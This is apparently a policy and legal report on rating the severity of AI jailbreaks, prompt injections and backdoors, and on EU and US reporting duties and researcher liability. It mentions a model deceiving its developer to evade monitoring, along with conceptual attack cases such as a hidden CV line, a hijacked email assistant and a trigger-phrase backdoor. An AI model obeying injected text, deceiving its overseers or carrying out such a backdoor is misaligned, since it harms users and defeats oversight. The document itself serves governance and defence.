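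Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker measures how often injections work. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. If the attacks were independent, the rates per attack would be about 0.16% and 17%. These figures would help a company choose a model, but they don't measure severity. An assistant with a 2.3% failure rate and access to the payroll may be a worse risk than one that fails almost every time but can only read a public calendar.

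Backdoors fit these scales even less well. Both rate a technique as less urgent if few people know it, which is usually right for a jailbreak that a researcher has found. But the attacker who planted a backdoor may be the only person who knows its trigger, and the secrecy that lowers the score also keeps everyone else from finding the trigger.

OWASP is developing a broader system, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Resilient Cyber, whose author is a founding member of the AIVSS project, says the system has reached version 0.8 and covers data poisoning, model manipulation and misaligned agents as well as jailbreaks. The project's first task is to score the risks on OWASP's list for agents. AIVSS may suit injections and backdoors better, though a single score for such different failures could be hard to interpret.

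Anthropic and the Forum also limit their scales to cyberattacks, and Anthropic's classifiers for cyber misuse exclude cryptocurrency theft and fraud without malware. Capability gain would be harder to measure in biology. Anthropic could give several models the same code and see which ones found the flaw, but comparing models' instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous would require knowing whether the instructions work, and testing them would be unsafe.

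Some measures avoid the problem by not using a baseline. According to its *JEF Framework Expansion*, 0DIN has added seven attributes for harms that its formula did not previously cover. FAR.AI's leaderboard is based on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) also announces a minimal standard of attacks that any frontier model should withstand. A model passes or fails on public techniques that other developers already block. A developer therefore can't use a competitor's poor safeguards as an excuse, whereas it can under a moving baseline.

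CNAS's proposal also applies to any domain. Under it, a jailbreak would be judged by its universality, how dangerous the unlocked content is and whether it was already available, and how many people could obtain or reproduce the technique. The remaining axis, depth, is whether the jailbreak gets one forbidden answer, lasts a whole conversation or keeps working while an agent carries out a long task. The other scales have no direct counterpart to depth, but the UK institute's work on Fable 5 shows why it is worth recording separately. According to CNAS's account of the model card, the institute had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours but needed days to extend it to long agent tasks.

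### Who does the grading?

Resilient Cyber warns that people will find it hard to trust a severity scale owned by the companies whose models it rates. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit, and *The AI Security Landscape*, which it published, lists six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their interests are not identical, as Amazon's report on Fable 5 showed, but none of them is neutral about jailbreaks of its own models. The scale also gives the most weight to capability gain, and a model's developer is usually best placed to run the tests needed to judge it.

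CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and assess its severity. In June, this would have let officials check the main factual question for themselves, which was whether Haiku 4.5 wrote the same exploit. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the directive against Fable 5. A department that has already withdrawn a model from its users also has a reason to find the jailbreak serious, so an outside reviewer would be useful here too.

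Ordinary software already has something like this. NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, where analysts check the CVSS judgements submitted with each new entry. For CVE-2021-45721, the analyst disagreed with the submitter on four of the eight judgements. The submitter thought that an attacker needed high privileges and could do serious damage to confidentiality and integrity. The analyst thought that the attacker needed no privileges, and that the damage was slight but crossed a security boundary. Both sets of judgements produce a CVSS score of 6.1, so the disagreement isn't visible from the scores alone.

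## Which laws and regulators apply?

Legal duties depend on whether an event meets a definition in a statute, such as a "vulnerability", a "serious incident" or a "personal data breach". A severity score may influence how quickly a company repairs a flaw, but it doesn't oblige anyone to report it. The main European and American laws don't define jailbreaks, prompt injections or backdoors, so a company has to work out which definition fits what happened to its email assistant. The definition can affect whether anyone must report the event, who must do so and how quickly.

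### Article 15 and high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to naming the attacks. Its strictest product rules apply to high-risk systems, which are used for certain sensitive purposes, such as choosing between job applicants, or serve as safety components in regulated products. The European Commission's *Article 15* sets out the rule on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

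Article 15 deals with accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs. Paragraph 4 requires a system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when it interacts with people. Paragraph 5 requires it to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, protections must cover data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

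Paragraph 5 clearly covers a backdoor planted through training data or altered weights. It probably also covers the job applicant's hidden line in a CV, because scoring applicants is a high-risk use and the applicant is allowed to send a CV but not to set the score. It is less clear whether it covers a jailbreak, because the person who carries it out is usually an authorised user, not a third party, and a model that writes what its user requested hasn't obviously made a mistake.

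Nolte and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that robustness and cybersecurity both require resilience against disruptions of performance. A jailbreak need not disrupt performance in the ordinary sense. The best one OpenAI found against GPT-5.6, for example, left the model about as capable as before. A lawyer could argue that refusing certain requests is part of the intended performance, and no court appears to have decided between these readings.

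Article 15 doesn't bind anyone yet. It was due to apply from August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Omnibus, postponed the high-risk requirements, largely because technical standards were late. Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with the listed sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. If retraining a model to resist attacks counted as such a change, a company would have a reason not to retrain a vulnerable system. An ordinary email assistant has none of the listed uses, so Article 15 will probably never apply to it.

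### A ban that depends on safeguards

Weak safeguards against one kind of content can now make a whole AI product illegal. Since 2 December 2026, the Omnibus has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for that purpose. It also applies to other systems if the images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent them and to correct misuse that the provider has observed or heard about.

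The regulation's recitals, which guide interpretation but aren't binding, treat getting around the safeguards as foreseeable misuse. They list refusal training alongside output controls, content classifiers, usage restrictions and abuse detection. A provider's liability therefore doesn't depend on whether a failed refusal is an alignment or a security problem. A jailbreak that people can repeat with ordinary prompts counts against the provider, while one that requires substantial retraining of an open model may not.

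According to the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The regulation sets no acceptable attack success rate, so regulators will face the measurement problems that make published defences hard to compare. A provider that learns of a circumvention, including from an outsider's report, has to take reasonable corrective measures, so it would be risky to receive such reports through a feedback button that nobody monitors.

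A company that uses a poorly safeguarded system for lawful work doesn't violate the ban, even if the system accidentally generates such an image. Providers who violate the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act has no comparable ban for malware or weapons instructions.

### The largest general-purpose models

For malware and weapons, the relevant duties fall on the developers of the largest models. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces much of the text. The duties are binding, and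 Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the Omnibus did not defer them.

Stealing a model's weights clearly breaches its cybersecurity, but it is less clear whether jailbreaking the model does. Either way, the developer has to deal with jailbreaks that create systemic risks, so the classification may change the legal basis for that duty more than the work it requires.

Developers can use the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to meet these duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as voluntary. Developers who follow it can use it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Those who don't sign it must comply with Article 55 in another way.

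The Code also supplies the deadlines that Article 55 lacks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists a first report within 2 to 15 days depending on severity, updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. Article 55 itself requires reporting only "without undue delay", so a developer that hasn't signed the Code has no set number of days, although BCLP attributes these limits to the Act.

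Most jailbreak reports would not trigger the Act's deadline for reporting serious incidents. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. If a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that gets a model to help with biological weapons, and reports it to the developer before anyone has used it, the risk is serious but no serious incident has occurred.

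Whether a developer must report a backdoor may depend on how the attacker planted it. An intruder who altered the weights on the developer's servers has committed a cybersecurity breach, and the Code's five-day reporting limit would apply if the breach was serious. If a stranger put poisoned documents on a public website instead, the resulting model could be identical, but nobody has broken into anything, so the developer may have nothing to report until the backdoor does some harm.

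High-risk systems have a separate reporting rule, Article 73, which the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance distinguishes from Article 55. Reports are due within 15 days in general, ten if the incident may have caused a death, and two for a widespread infringement, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes the Commission's position that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but says it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

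It is unclear whether Article 73 applies yet. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date. The Omnibus then postponed three sections of the Act, none of which contains Article 73. But one of them contains the rule for deciding which systems are high-risk, so the reporting duty may not apply to anyone until December 2027.

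### Who enforces the AI Act

The AI Office is part of the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Omnibus also put the AI Office in sole charge of most products made by the underlying model's developer or by another company in the same corporate group.

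National authorities supervise most other products. If a software company builds an email assistant on another developer's model, a national authority would therefore supervise the assistant and the AI Office would supervise the model. EchoLeak would probably have involved both regulators. The split is most awkward for prompt injections like EchoLeak, because each company could blame the other before a different authority.

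For products within its remit, the AI Office can order a company to provide access to its system, explain how it works and keep documents, and it can inspect the company's premises. It can also accept binding commitments from the company instead of finding a breach. If a company ignores its orders, the AI Office can impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. A national authority that suspects a breach in one of these products can refer it to the AI Office, which has up to four months to say whether it will act. That is far too slow to contain a jailbreak, though it may be reasonable for a legal investigation.

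### When the Cyber Resilience Act applies

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires much faster reporting. It covers products with digital elements, from routers to phone apps, and defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw in such a product that a cyber threat can exploit. Most of its duties begin in December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products once they learn that someone is actively exploiting it. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go through a single platform to a national computer security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

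The definition makes no exception for AI, and it seems broad enough to cover an assistant's tendency to obey strangers' emails. But a vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the system owner's permission. A stranger stealing invoices through the assistant would meet this condition. EchoLeak would not have met it if, as Microsoft stated, nobody had exploited the flaw outside the research. The malware jailbreak is a less clear case. The employer presumably didn't permit it, but the employee attacked neither the employer's data nor its computers, and a manufacturer could argue that the assistant's own security remained intact.

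The Act covers only commercially supplied products. That includes an assistant sold as an app and any remote processing by its manufacturer that the app needs to work. It generally doesn't include a service that people use only through a website, or an assistant that a company builds for its own staff. Open models that nobody makes money from are mostly outside the Act too. It seems unsettled whether the Act covers models that a company sells as a download, because it defines software as computer code and a file of weights is a long list of numbers. A lawyer could argue that the weights are part of a program because they do nothing without one.

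Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system that meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers it. This doesn't extend to accuracy or robustness. A company may therefore need only one set of evidence if it treats injected instructions as a cybersecurity matter, but it would have to show separately that it complies with Article 15 if it treats them as a lack of robustness.

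### Voluntary rules and an export order in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of these two Acts. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, relies mainly on voluntary cooperation with companies. It directs the Treasury, working with the National Security Agency and CISA, to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate scans for software vulnerabilities, confirm the findings, and organise the distribution of patches.

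The order binds the agencies, but companies can choose whether to take part. It does not define a software vulnerability or mention jailbreaks. The clearinghouse's tasks would suit EchoLeak's faulty link filter, which Microsoft could patch, much better than a prompt that gets past a model's refusals. The clearinghouse is therefore different from the one Barton-Cooper and Gleave want for jailbreaks, despite the shared name.

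The order also provides for classified tests to identify models with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers of such models may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order specifies that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later, the government used export controls against Claude Fable 5 after a report of a jailbreak. A person familiar with the matter told Axios, in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime". An official said that any model at or above the level of Anthropic's Mythos would have to go through the administration.

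The order and the export directive don't strictly contradict each other. The order's statement about licensing limits only what that section authorises, but the government's power over exports comes from a statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act also exempts most export decisions from the usual court review of agency actions.

Lawyers can still dispute whether a foreigner who uses a model over the internet has received an export. The user never gets the weights, and the Commerce Department had earlier advised that remote use of software in the cloud is generally not an export of that software. But a model's answers may contain technical information that is subject to export controls. No court appears to have ruled on the question. A jailbreak can lead to a model's withdrawal in the United States even though no federal law specifically requires the developer to report the jailbreak.

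The order's criminal section directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, including those who use AI agents to access data unlawfully. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* points out that this means enforcing existing statutes. The stranger who hijacks the email assistant fits the order's description well, but the employee who only obtains malware does not, at least until somebody uses it.

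Federal guidance on securing agents is voluntary as well. In January 2026 CAISI requested public comments on securing agents. The threats it described included indirect prompt injection, data poisoning, models with deliberate backdoors, and models that pursue misaligned objectives without anyone having tampered with them. So in CAISI's view, misalignment can itself be a security threat if the agent's behaviour endangers data or systems. This view is broader than Lin and colleagues' division by intent.

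### What California and New York count as an incident

State law does impose reporting duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

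- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

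How a failure is classified can determine whether a developer must report it under California's law. If an intruder plants a backdoor in a model's weights that leaks thousands of files, the developer has no critical safety incident to report unless someone is hurt. If the model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, the developer may have to report it before any harm occurs. The legislature evidently considered such deception a warning of something worse. That is a reasonable judgement about catastrophes, but it leaves ordinary theft to other laws.

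Jailbreaks are covered only if they create a catastrophic risk, meaning one that involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon can qualify. A cyberattack qualifies only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so malware that an employee requests and then uses would probably fall outside the definition, however much damage it did.

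New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it largely follows California's approach, but developers will have 72 hours to report safety incidents. The version the legislature passed in 2025 defined safety incidents more broadly, to include a critical failure of technical controls that showed an increased risk of critical harm. That would have given officials a better basis for demanding reports of serious jailbreaks before anyone was hurt.

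### The three cases under these rules

Suppose a software company in the EU sells the email assistant as an app to a European business for its staff. The model comes from an outside developer and is large enough to fall under Article 55. The invoices and leaked files contain personal data, so the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies. It requires the organisation responsible for the data to report a breach within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.

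| Case | Law | Who must report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak: malware for an employee | AI Act, Article 55, if the malware leads to a serious incident | The model's developer | AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary Code |
| Prompt injection: invoices sent to a stranger | GDPR | The business using the assistant | National data protection authority | 72 hours |
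| | Cyber Resilience Act | The assistant's maker | National response team and ENISA | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 |
| Backdoor: files leak when a phrase appears | GDPR | The business using the assistant | National data protection authority | 72 hours |
| | Cyber Resilience Act, if an attacker used the phrase | The assistant's maker | National response team and ENISA | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 |
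| | AI Act, Article 55, if the tampering or leak is a serious incident | The model's developer | AI Office | Without undue delay; 5 days under the Code for a serious cybersecurity breach |

SB 53 is missing from the table because none of the cases, as described, involves an injury or a catastrophe.

The jailbreak case has the largest gap in reporting duties. No one has to report anything until the malware harms somebody, and even then the developer would first have to learn that its model had written it. A business that discovers the jailbreak in its own logs has no legal duty to report it.

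Prompt injection, by contrast, can trigger overlapping reporting duties. One email can set two reporting deadlines for two companies, and the maker may not know about the theft until its customer reports it. A bank or an energy supplier may also have to file a third report under NIS2, the EU directive on the security of essential services, which requires an early warning within 24 hours. The Commission's draft guidance would reduce some of this duplication for high-risk systems. According to Latham & Watkins, companies in sectors with equivalent reporting rules would use Article 73 only for violations of fundamental rights.

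Even with all this reporting, the model's developer may not hear about an attack. From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component of its product will have to inform whoever makes or maintains the component. It is not obvious whether this covers a model that runs on another company's servers and that the assistant only accesses over the internet. If it doesn't, the developer, who is best placed to train the model against the attack, may find out only if a customer chooses to report it.

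The legal duties for a backdoor depend partly on intent. In the earlier example, two assistants have identical weights, but one was poisoned by a stranger and the other by accident. If both leak files, both leaks are data breaches under the GDPR, which covers accidental disclosure. But the Cyber Resilience Act's duty to report active exploitation requires a malicious actor, so it would apply only to the assistant the stranger poisoned. A business that finds the trigger phrase before any file has leaked has no reporting deadline, although a warning would do the most good then.

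### What a researcher risks

Classifying these flaws as security vulnerabilities can legally protect the people who look for them or expose them to liability. The main American computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they were given. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who took a bribe to search a database had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was allowed to use the database. By analogy, a researcher who jailbreaks a chatbot through their own account has probably broken the provider's terms but not this law.

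The analogy is uncertain, and no court appears to have ruled on a jailbreak. If a model's refusal is a security control that closes off part of the system, a prosecutor could argue that a jailbreak enters an area that was off limits. A researcher who describes refusals as access controls in a paper would be supporting that argument. Studying prompt injection on live systems is riskier. Someone who sends a test email to a stranger's assistant and receives that stranger's files has obtained data without permission, whatever the motive. Researchers can avoid this by attacking only their own accounts and data.

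In 2022 the Justice Department instructed federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy defines such research as testing, investigating or correcting a "security flaw or vulnerability" in a way designed to avoid harm. A study of data theft by prompt injection easily fits that definition, but a study of whether a model will write racist abuse or explain how to make a nerve agent may not, unless failing to refuse counts as a security flaw. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing.

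Copyright law is a separate worry for researchers who test AI systems. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The US Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and one already existed for security research. Researchers requested another for testing generative AI for bias and other harmful outputs, but the Office declined to recommend it in October 2024. The Office attributed the obstacles researchers described, such as account suspensions and restrictive terms, to the companies that run the platforms rather than to section 1201. The decision didn't make red teaming illegal, but it left researchers without the legal certainty they wanted. Even with an exemption, companies could still have closed their accounts.

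Researchers in Europe who test for the newly banned images may break the law themselves, because in many countries merely producing or possessing sexual images of children is a crime. The recitals of the Omnibus describe red teaming to check compliance with the ban as legitimate, but tie this to defences in national law. A researcher would need to check that the relevant country has such a defence before starting.

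Private promises fill some of these gaps. In March 2024 Longpre and other researchers called on AI companies to offer a safe harbour, meaning a commitment not to sue or suspend people who test their systems in good faith. Several companies now include such terms in their disclosure policies. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research because conventional terms for security research didn't clearly cover AI. Customers who adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI testing as authorised.

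Authorisation from the system's owner removes the main element of the computer-crime offence, but one company cannot authorise tests on another's system. A researcher testing whether an injection works on an assistant that one company built from another's model should get permission from both companies, or at least confirm that both policies cover the test. A policy that covers only "security vulnerabilities" may leave out jailbreaks if the same company's bounty rules exclude them as content problems.
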